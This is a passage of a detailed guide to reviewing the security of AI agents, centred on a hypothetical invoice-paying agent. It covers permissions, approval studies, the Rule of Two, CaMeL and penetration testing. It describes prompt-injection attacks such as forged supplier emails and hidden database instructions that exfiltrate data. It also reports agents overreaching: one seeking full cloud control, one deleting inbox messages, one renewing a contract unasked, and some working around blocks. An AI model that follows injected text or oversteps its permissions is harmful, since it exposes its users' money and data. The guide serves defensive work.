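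The reviewer should get the list of permissions from the systems that accept the credentials, such as the bank and the accounting software, and include any permissions the agent's account inherits from its groups and roles. If the company had set up the invoice agent's account by copying a clerk's, the account might also be able to create new suppliers. The agent has no tool for that, but someone who stole the credential could create suppliers without using the agent's tools.

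A tool's label can be equally misleading. Ma and colleagues showed this with a "read-only" reporting tool that logged in to a database as an administrator. Text planted in the agent's context led to a command that deleted a table of names and email addresses. The database log recorded the deletion as a normal action by an authenticated account.

The reviewer next considers which other agents the agent can instruct. If the invoice agent could send instructions to a treasury agent that moves money between the company's accounts, those transfers would belong on the invoice agent's list, even though it has no credential for them.

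Permissions also need to be judged in combination. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. Parkinson and colleagues use a rule that an agent should never, within one session, combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or communicate with outsiders. The invoice agent has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, looks up confidential contracts, and can send messages and money. Removing any one of them would make the agent useless in its present form. The company could divide the work between separate agents, but whether that helps depends on what data passes between them, which the architecture review has to trace.

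### Comparing each action with the task

The reviewer marks every action as read, write, send or spend, so that the finance director can judge the list without knowing the tools' names. An action is reversible if the company can undo it in time and undoing it would repair the harm. Restoring a supplier's old account number takes a minute but does not bring back money already sent to the new one. Reading can be irreversible even though it changes nothing, because nobody can recall information once it has left the company.

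The owner should then write down what the task requires, without consulting the agent. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes earlier tests in which leading models, asked to set permission boundaries, both withheld access that a task needed and granted access it did not need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of how agents choose their own tools. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time.

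Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an example from the AI developer's own offices. An employee asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing data, but the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check stopped it.

Usage logs help reviewers find permissions the agent may not need. If the agent hasn't used a permission for three months, the owner should have to justify keeping it, though some permissions are needed only at year end.

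Removing an unnecessary permission is the best remedy because nobody has to monitor it afterwards. A cap works when the task needs an action only on a small scale. Human approval is for decisions that depend on something the software cannot check, such as whether a supplier really has changed banks.

A cap can apply to each action or to a total. The invoice agent's original cap is per payment, so ten fraudulent payments of $100,000 would all pass. A daily cap on the total would stop this if the bank or the payment program counts every payment from every copy of the agent. An attacker could still take a small amount each day, or use up the daily allowance to delay genuine payments.

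Parkinson and colleagues propose applying the same idea to access in general. An agent would start with few permissions and spend from a budget to get more for a limited time. The price would rise as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination. They present this as a design for further research and have not shown that agents would spend the budget sensibly.

### How human approval fails

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared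 after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers were not protecting their own work or money, so a finance employee might be more careful, but only a very large difference would make 13.6 per cent acceptable for payments. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

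Better prompts help, at a cost in time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The volunteers used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
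| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. An employee who sees one forged request a year would probably be less alert than the volunteers were.

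Asking people to set rules in advance does not necessarily stop an agent from overstepping. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action let through about 40 per cent of those seven. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and let through about 60 per cent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they usually said yes. A company that knows an action is unacceptable should therefore block it outright.

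Evidence from ordinary use also suggests that user approval can be a weak safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (some reports involved both). Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore show only that people were tired or in a hurry.

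Approval therefore works best when requests are few and the approver can consult something other than the agent's screen. For example, a phone call to a supplier provides information that an attacker's email cannot alter. None of these studies tested phone checks, so they do not show how often such a check would fail.

### The invoice agent's permission table

Applied to the invoice agent, the review produces this table.

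| Action | Type | Can the company undo it? | What the task needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier mailbox | Read | Not if the contents leave the company | All messages from suppliers | Keep |
| Look up contracts | Read | Not if the contents leave the company | The contract behind each invoice | Keep |
| Save notes in memory | Write | Yes, if someone notices a false note | Suppliers' billing habits | Keep |
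| Change a supplier's bank details | Write | The record, yes; payments already sent, often not | Occasional changes that the supplier really requested | A person confirms each change by phone before it takes effect |
| Send email | Send | No | Replies and payment confirmations | Keep, and record the remaining risk |
| Release a payment | Spend | Often not | Payment of invoices that match a contract | The agent alone may release $5,000 a day in total; a person releases the rest |

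The first change adds the confirmation step that the vendor's auditor had assumed customers already had. Whether it works depends on where the employee gets the phone number. A forged email will often include a number that the fraudster answers, and a number from the supplier's record is no safer, because the agent can edit that record. The employee should take the number from the signed contract, which the agent can read but not change.

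The payment limit reduces how much a fraudster can obtain in a day without involving a person, but it also means the agent does less of the work. The $48,000 invoice that it used to pay by itself now has to wait for an employee. If many invoices exceed the limit, the employee will face a stream of requests, which people handle badly. The company could instead present the day's larger payments as one list, with recently changed accounts at the top. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3 per cent of individual requests. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully.

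The agent keeps its existing email permissions because it has to answer suppliers, so it could still send contract terms to an outsider. The owner should either accept that risk in writing or pay for another control.

### Testing the limits and repeating the review

The limits have to be in software that the agent cannot change. An instruction such as "never pay more than $5,000 a day" only makes the agent less likely to exceed the limit. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it begin deleting messages from her inbox.

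To test the daily limit, the reviewer uses the agent's credentials in a copy of the payment system, without the model. After a payment of $3,000, a second one of $2,500 on the same day should fail. The reviewer then submits both payments at the same time, since a badly written program may check each against the old total and accept both. The reviewer would also try to change an account number without a confirmation, raise the limit, and log in with a revoked credential. Because the payment system follows fixed rules, a reviewer can learn much more about it from a few well-chosen tests than they could about the model. The reviewer also runs some ordinary invoices to confirm that the agent can still do its job.

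The reviewer then sets a date for the next review. Three months is reasonable for an agent that can spend money, but the review should happen sooner if the company adds a tool, changes a role or connects another agent, or if the agent's owner leaves.

### The joint government guidance

Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued their guidance on agents in May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five classes:

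- **Privilege:** agents with too much access, and attackers who use an agent's identity.
- **Design and configuration:** poor setup, including outdated authorisation checks and weak separation between systems.
- **Behaviour:** agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways, mislead people or follow an attacker's instructions.
- **Structural:** failures that spread through connected agents, tools and data sources.
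- **Accountability:** decisions and logs that make it hard to establish what caused an action.

A permission review mainly addresses the privilege class and part of design and configuration. It can also limit the damage from bad behaviour, but it doesn't make that behaviour less likely.

The guidance illustrates privilege risk with an invented scenario about a procurement agent much like the invoice agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when first deploying it. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the agent's identity. The scenario shows why a reviewer cannot skip a tool just because it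 seems unimportant.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Their conclusion is milder, recommending gradual deployment "beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks", which makes those tasks a starting point rather than a limit. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* also reported them as a starting point, and quoted the acting director of CISA, the US cyber agency, expressing support for AI adoption. The rest of the guidance fits this reading better. It describes how to increase an agent's autonomy in stages and when to require approval for high-impact actions, and an organisation that always kept to low-risk tasks would have little use for that advice.

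Some companies have already gone further than the strict wording allows. In early 2026, Forrester surveyed 1,279 people who managed or influenced their organisations' finances. On average, they said 11 per cent of core finance workflows ran autonomously with minimal human input. A vendor commissioned the survey, and respondents may have counted simple automation. Figures from ONS, the UK's statistics office, suggest slower adoption. In June 2026, about 35 per cent of British businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, and only 10 per cent of those used it extensively. ONS did not count agents separately, so the number of agents with access to payments remains unknown.

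Widespread use would not make these agents safe, and a company can run a badly configured one for a long time before anyone attacks it. But the agencies support their restriction with reasoning and invented scenarios, not figures on losses. The advice works best as a default, with owners required to justify any exception in writing. The invoice agent still fails the strict wording after the two changes because it handles confidential contracts, so a company that keeps it should record why it is departing from the advice.

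### What a permission review misses

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file and send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the breach. The invoice agent could also pay a genuine supplier twice for the same $2,000 delivery without violating anything in the permission table.

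*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that blocking an action may also lead an agent to look for another way to reach the same goal. If the invoice agent can't change a supplier's bank account, it might email the new details to a colleague and ask them to make the change manually.

The table also leaves out software flaws, so it is accurate only if the programs enforcing the limits work. Huang and colleagues looked at 87 popular open-source MCP projects and found 8 with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the tool server. Such an attacker could use the server's credentials directly and bypass any limit the server enforces. This is a reason to have the bank enforce the $5,000 limit, if it offers that service, and to commission a penetration test.

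Permissions also tend to grow between reviews. *MCP-38* describes tool servers that request more access when they gain a feature and keep that access after the feature is removed. Employees add access too, often to fix an urgent problem, and have little reason to remove it once the agent works again.

Finally, a tool may do things that its description omits. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an AI-based checker to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the underlying code and found mismatches in 9.93 per cent. They illustrate the problem with a weather tool that also stores the user's searches, updates a profile and reports each query to an analytics service. The most common mismatch was a description that promised more than the code could do, so 9.93 per cent is not the share of dangerous tools. The rate is still too high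 for a reviewer to rely on descriptions of tools that handle payments or confidential data. Someone has to read the code of those tools, or test them and record what they change and which outside addresses they contact.

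## Reviewing the system's architecture and data flows

An architecture review follows information through the whole system to find out how a stranger's text could lead to a payment or a leak, whereas a permission review mostly treats an agent's actions one at a time. The reviewer assumes that someone will eventually manipulate the model and looks for whatever would limit the damage.

### Tracing paths from outsiders to actions

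The reviewer first draws a diagram of the system's components and the data that passes between them. For the invoice agent, the components are the mailbox, the model, the program that runs it, the memory, the contract archive, the accounting system and the connection to the bank. Configuration files, code and network records are better sources for this diagram than product documentation, which may leave out connections that nobody thought of as features.

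The next step is to mark the trust boundaries. One runs between the internet and the mailbox, and another between the company and the provider that hosts the model. A third, which is easier to miss, runs between the model and the program that carries out its requests. Once the model has read a stranger's email, its output is no more trustworthy than the email.

The reviewer then marks every place where an outsider can write. Outsiders can send email to the mailbox, suppliers draft parts of the contracts in the archive, and the agent's notes may repeat claims from emails. From each place, the reviewer follows the arrows to every action that would cost money, disclose information or be hard to undo. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends the same procedure and tells reviewers to check each path for an "independent boundary",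 a control that still works when the model is mistaken or manipulated.

With the changes from the permission review in place, the invoice agent has these main paths:

| Path | What would stop a manipulated model? |
|---|---|
| Email → payment | The $5,000 daily limit; an employee releases anything above it |
| Email → new bank details → payment | An employee's phone call to the supplier |
| Email → contract look-up → email to an outsider | Only the instruction to keep contracts confidential |
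| Email → note in memory → later payment or email | Nothing stops the note; the payment limit still applies |
| Contract text → payment or email | The payment limit, but nothing for email |

OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. For the invoice agent's payments, this is now $5,000 a day. For contracts, it is a leak of the whole archive, because nobody has to approve a look-up or an outgoing email. The permission review left the owner to accept or reduce that risk, and the diagram shows that one email could be enough to exploit it.

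### Controls in code and instructions to the model

The company told the invoice agent to match every invoice to a contract before paying. An attacker might use a forged email to get the model to skip this check, for instance by claiming that the contract is up for renewal and the old terms apply until then. If the payment program itself refused any payment without a matching contract, the email's wording would make no difference. The reviewer should therefore label each control on the diagram as enforced, if software applies it, or advisory, if it depends on the model following an instruction.

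An AI filter that scans emails for hidden instructions is also advisory, even though it is separate software, because its result depends on wording the attacker chooses. The EchoLeak email got past such a filter. OpenAI also classes reviewing models as advisory, and advises companies never to rely on them alone to prevent an action that must not happen automatically.

OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which is another reason to have the bank enforce the payment limit.

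### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A simple rule helps a reviewer identify dangerous designs before studying them in detail. The software developer Simon Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, because the untrusted content carries instructions that tell the agent to read the private data and send it to the attacker.

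The outward channel is often the hardest to recognise. Willison points out that any tool that can request a web address can send out stolen data, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. EchoLeak worked this way. Vendors usually fixed such flaws by closing the outward channel, but they cannot do this for a customer who combines tools from several suppliers.

Willison's rule is about theft of data. An attacker who wants the invoice agent to pay a false invoice needs no private information and no stolen document. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on the trifecta, covers this case as well. It says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

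- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Parkinson and colleagues applied essentially the same rule to permissions. Meta illustrates the rule with three invented agents that each give up a different property. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking, and the assistant can't open web addresses it has constructed itself. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, but in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A coding agent changes a company's internal systems, so it reads only material from approved authors.

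Meta allows two exceptions. An agent that needs all three properties may run under supervision, with human approval or "another reliable means of validation". It may also change configuration during a session, for example by reading the web and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to break the attacker's path, which could reopen if the agent's memory carries web text into a later session.

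Human approval is the weaker of these exceptions, because few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. An agent that meets the rule can also mislead people. If the invoice agent could only recommend payments, it would lack the third property, but a forged email might still lead it to make a convincing recommendation that a busy clerk accepts.

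The invoice agent breaks Meta's rule because it has all three properties and can spend $5,000 a day without supervision. The rule would apply equally if the limit were $5 million, but a company could reasonably accept the risk at $5,000. That reasoning does not extend to the open path to the contract archive, where no limit applies.

### What the threat-modelling methods add

Threat modelling means working out systematically what could go wrong with a design. The most familiar method is Microsoft's STRIDE, in which the reviewer considers six threats for each component and connection: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the invoice agent's mailbox, spoofing would be a forged supplier address, and denial of service might be a flood of small invoices that uses up the daily payment allowance. STRIDE helps a reviewer who is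 thinking about fraud remember to check availability and logs as well. However, it was not designed for language models and doesn't help the reviewer anticipate how an attacker might word an email.

Reviewers can use catalogues of known attacks to turn a vague threat, such as "tampering with memory", into a specific attack that someone can test. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for agentic applications for 2026. ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, groups techniques against AI systems by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend material from both organisations, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP's agentic list addresses part of that gap. Catalogues contain only attacks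 that someone has already described, so an agent that withstands every listed attack may still have a weakness unique to it.

System-theoretic analysis deals with failures in which no component is broken. The best-known method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses the organisation wants to avoid. The analyst diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could cause harm if the controller gave it wrongly, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late.

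Suppose the invoice agent orders a payment and the bank's confirmation arrives late. The agent orders the payment again because it hasn't received the confirmation. There is no attacker, and the agent, the bank and the network have all worked as designed. STRIDE could easily miss this, but an STPA analyst would find it by asking what information the agent has when it sends the command.

OpenAI describes a similar problem with a hypothetical invoice agent. The agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract.

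OpenAI finds it easier to model separate components, such as credentials and tools, and then combine the results. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider component-level analysis insufficient because many risks come from interactions, and they recommend STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec. Starting with components is sensible for a small team, but the team should then examine interactions too. STPA takes time and requires people who know the business, so for the invoice agent I'm inclined to reserve it for payments and changes of bank details.

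### How CaMeL limits manipulation

Some designs restrict what a manipulated model can do, whatever an attacker writes. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it grew out of a design he had proposed two years earlier. In that design, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a quarantined model that has no tools.

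This separation protects the plan but not the data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. A malicious email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives the email's text, but it can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's.

CaMeL deals with both problems, in four steps:

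1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line. The quarantined model returns its answer as a value in a fixed format, here an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so its tag marks it as untrusted.
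4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might allow email to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

The malicious email can still supply a false address, but the interpreter will not send anything there without approval. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack.

Someone has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden, as Willison reports, and also predicts that users will tire of approving exceptions.

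### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that sets 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings and inserts attacks into them. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full set. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the competing defence completed 59.

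In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the effect of CaMeL's policy checks on task completion separately from that of the rest of the design. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each with two models. Without the checks, CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the runs with one model and 71 per cent with the other. With the checks on, it completed 37.5 per cent with both, and no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and this comparison also comes from researchers presenting their own system. But completions fell by nearly half, which is a large drop, and the policy checks that caused it are the part of CaMeL that protects the data.

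Many of the failed tasks require an agent to do what the policy forbids. If a user asks it to read and pay a bill, the payee's account number comes from an untrusted file, so a strict policy blocks the payment. Other tasks fail because the privileged model must write the whole plan before seeing any data, so it cannot add a step if the data require one.

The perfect security scores also depend on which attacks were tested. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack required an action that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. For example, an attacker cannot make an agent send money if its plan is only to summarise transactions. Separating the plan from the data generally defeats these attacks without any policy, so only the other 47 combinations are much of a test of the policy checks. An assessor who sees "0 per cent" in a vendor's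 report should ask how many of the attacks could have used the steps already in the plan.

The computing overhead looks more manageable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for Fides, another system that tracks where data came from. Fides used far more tokens because it called its planning model again at every step. In the same work, manipulated screen images still got past the additional checks on data.

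### When protected agents work together

The permission review did not establish whether splitting the invoice agent's work between several agents would be safer. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents in October 2026, each with its own CaMeL protection, and showed that an attack could still succeed.

In one experiment, a coordinating agent was asked to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. It asked a database agent for the records and had a quarantined model summarise them. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent put the summary, which contained the hidden instruction, inside its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user.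 Its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step that sent the applicants' data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They also prove that if agents can pass on tool results in their requests to each other, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence another agent's plan.

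The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions in one part and can refer by name to the data in the other, but cannot see that data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its tags when it passes between agents.

The researchers tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and design. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering.

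These tests ran without any security policies. They therefore support the claim that outsiders could not add steps to the plan, but do not show what drawbacks a useful set of policies would have. Even under multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can determine which planned steps the system takes and what values it uses.

On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. More capable models seem better at planning ahead, so this kind of protection may reduce task completion less as models improve.

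In the invoice agent's case, if one agent reads the mail and sends a payment agent the message "Please pay the following" with a free-text summary of the email, a reviewer should treat the payment agent as if it read the email itself.

### Redesigning the invoice agent

CaMeL writes a new plan for each request because a general assistant's tasks vary. Paying an invoice takes the same steps every time, so a programmer can write the plan once. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper that recommends restricting agents in this way, deliberately preventing them "from solving arbitrary tasks".

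In the redesigned system, the model reads one email at a time in a fresh session, without tools or memory. It may output only an invoice number, an amount and a supplier code. An ordinary program rejects any output in the wrong format and any code that is not on the supplier list. It then looks for a matching purchase order, the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price. It also checks that the goods have arrived and that nobody has already paid the invoice.

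If everything matches, the program pays the account in the supplier's record, even if the email gives a different one. The $5,000 daily limit still applies, so the $48,000 invoice from earlier would go on an employee's list with its purchase order attached. The program confirms payments with a standard message to the address on record. Employees handle everything else, including disputes and requests to change bank details.

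This closes the path from an email to the contract archive and back out, because the model can no longer open the archive or write to anyone. It also closes the path through memory. A hidden instruction to forward all contracts can now produce at most three wrong values.

Those values still matter because an attacker can choose them. A fraudster who learns that a supplier has an open order for $4,000 could send a false invoice for that amount, but the program would pay the real supplier, so the fraudster would gain nothing without control of the supplier's account. A dishonest supplier, which does control its account, could send a second invoice for the same delivery under a new number, and this would pass the check for duplicates. The program would catch it if the first payment had used up the order, but not if the order was open-ended, as orders for monthly maintenance often are. An attacker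 could also use up another supplier's order with false invoices, so that the program rejects the genuine invoice.

Garby and colleagues found the same limit in their own agent. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Tracking where the data came from could not help, because the user had told the agent to act on that file. Someone has to compare the request with information the attacker doesn't control, such as a purchase order or a delivery record.

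After the redesign, the company needs accurate purchase orders for everything it buys, and its employees must again answer suppliers' questions. The model no longer chooses any actions, so the system is hardly an agent any more. These drawbacks are worth accepting for a company that mainly wanted to stop typing in invoices, but a company that bought the agent to handle correspondence would lose much of what it paid for.

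### Whether better models make restrictions unnecessary

Supporters of more robust models can point to rapid progress. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on an unprotected GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time, while none succeeded against the newer GPT-5.5. If this continues, a company that restricts its agents may be giving up half their usefulness to prevent attacks that hardly ever work. Meta presents its Rule of Two as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Willison, usually a sceptic, takes Claude Code's new default of automatic checking as a sign that Anthropic is confident in it.

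OpenAI warns that restrictions may also push employees towards unsupervised tools if they get in the way of legitimate work. Rules about data can also miss problems that require judgement to catch. A program that checks only three values would not detect that a false invoice uses an unusual tone or describes goods the supplier does not sell, but a good model might.

Those who favour restrictions reply that attackers adapt, unlike a fixed benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves caution against reading the GPT-5.5 result as general robustness, and cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested. Willison argues that a defence that stops 95 per cent of attacks would fail by the normal standards of web security, because attackers will look for the remaining 5 per cent. Anyone can write to the invoice agent's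 mailbox as often as they like. The supplier can also replace the model at any time, whereas a payment limit stays in place until the company changes it.

Restrictions also work when there is no attacker. In the Medicare case, a network rule that limited OpenAI's agent to approved sites could have stopped it. Resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because the agent was not following hidden instructions.

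Restrictions are easier to justify when an action is hard to reverse and the task is narrow enough to restrict without losing much usefulness. Paying invoices meets both conditions, so even a much better model would not justify removing the purchase-order check. For an assistant that drafts internal summaries, the usefulness lost to strict controls could outweigh the harm they prevent. To change the conclusion for payments, supporters of robust models would need to show a failure rate low enough for the sums at stake, in tests where attackers had time to adapt to the particular system.

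### How the review can fail

A diagram can leave out a channel, such as the image loading that EchoLeak exploited, or go out of date. OpenAI notes that a connector that only reads data today may gain the ability to write after an update, and recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them. Assessors can check for such errors in the diagram by sending the agent a test email containing a distinctive phrase, then searching the memory, logs and outgoing traffic for the phrase in places where the diagram doesn't show the email's contents going.

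Guarantees like CaMeL's hold only for the stated policy and only if the data is tagged correctly. Suppose the company's policy allows payments to any account in the supplier records, and tags those records as trusted. If the agent could edit the records in response to an email, an attacker could use one to change the account and then wait for the next genuine invoice. The interpreter would enforce the policy correctly and send the money to the attacker. The reviewer therefore needs to check who can write to each source tagged as trusted.

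The enforcing code can also have flaws. Garby and colleagues found several in CaMeL's interpreter. One arises when a program sets a marker called "rich" to true and changes it to false only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that change, so the interpreter never records that the marker depends on the confidential balance. A later line can then send an email if the marker is true, revealing that the balance is high. Another flaw was in how CaMeL retries after the policy blocks an attempt. Whether an attempt is blocked can reveal one small fact about secret data, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

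Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter so that a computer could check proofs of its security. The proofs still assume that the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. Multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw with skipped lines, so its current software falls short of its theoretical guarantee. The matching program in the redesigned invoice system would be far shorter than any of these interpreters and easier to inspect, but every automatic payment would depend on it. Its handling of unusual amounts, repeated invoice numbers and simultaneous requests therefore deserves as much testing as the model does.

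## Commissioning a penetration test of an agent

So far, the assessor has relied on documents, settings and diagrams. In a penetration test, the company pays specialists to attack the invoice agent. Suppose the company has adopted the limits from the permission review, so the agent can release at most $5,000 a day on its own and an employee confirms new bank details by phone. It has not yet paid for the redesign and wants to know how well the current agent withstands an attack.

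### What a conventional test finds

Testers usually begin by finding out which servers they can reach and what software runs on them. They look up known flaws in that software, try weak or leaked passwords, and send unexpected input to see whether a program mishandles it. Once one of these methods works, they use the new access to look for more weaknesses, until they reach the agreed goal or run out of time.

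In the invoice agent's case, the testers find an old configuration file on an internal web server. It contains the password for a service account (a login for a program rather than a person) that the vendor created to install the agent. The account still works and can edit supplier records. Because the phone check covers only changes that the agent requests, the testers can replace a test supplier's bank details directly, without sending the agent an email.

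This finding is easy to confirm, since the password works every time. The company disables the account and sets the accounting system to hold every change of bank details until someone confirms it. When the testers try the login again, it fails.

Conventional tools can overlook AI software. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a Tencent security lab, that scanners recognise programs by comparing their responses with a database, which may not include new AI components. Some AI projects also number their versions irregularly, so a scanner can misjudge whether a known flaw affects them. The lab's open-source scanner has 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 AI components. A buyer should ask whether the testers' tools recognise the components around the agent.

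AI may make this part of the work cheaper. According to a December 2025 item in Gray Swan's *Latest News*, purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals in a real penetration test, at a fraction of the cost. Gray Swan sells AI security testing and ran the study with Stanford, so it has an interest in the result.

### What changes when a model can be persuaded

The testers also pose as a small supplier with a contract for $300 a month. They email an invoice for $4,800, worded to make payment look like a necessary step in checking the contract. The agent pays the $4,800 into the account on record for that supplier.

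A vulnerability scanner would not detect this attack, because the attack uses no software flaw. The finding is also harder to reproduce than a leaked password, since the same email works only 4 of the 20 times the testers send it. The purchase-order check from the architecture review would fix the problem more reliably than another sentence in the agent's instructions.

Finding such weaknesses takes red teaming, which is authorised testing towards an attacker's goal and, for agents, includes attempts to manipulate the model. Yang and colleagues argue that a test is valid only if it can produce the kind of evidence its claim needs. They distinguish four kinds, which apply to the invoice agent as follows:

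| Claim | Evidence needed | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| No reachable server has a flaw listed in the scanner's database | Signature: a recognisable version or response | Scan the servers |
| The payment program counts every payment towards the daily limit | Semantic: an understanding of what the code does | Review the code, then try to exceed the limit |
| A supplier's email can cause an unauthorised payment | Behavioural: an action by the running agent | Carry out one successful attack |
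| Such emails rarely succeed | Statistical: the results of many attempts | Send many different emails and repeat them |

Yang and colleagues recommend the cheapest method that can produce the necessary evidence. A vendor's clean scan, however many servers it covers, does not show that the vendor's agent resists malicious emails. Paying for elaborate red teaming to find an open server is also a mistake when a scan can find one.

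### The terms to agree beforehand

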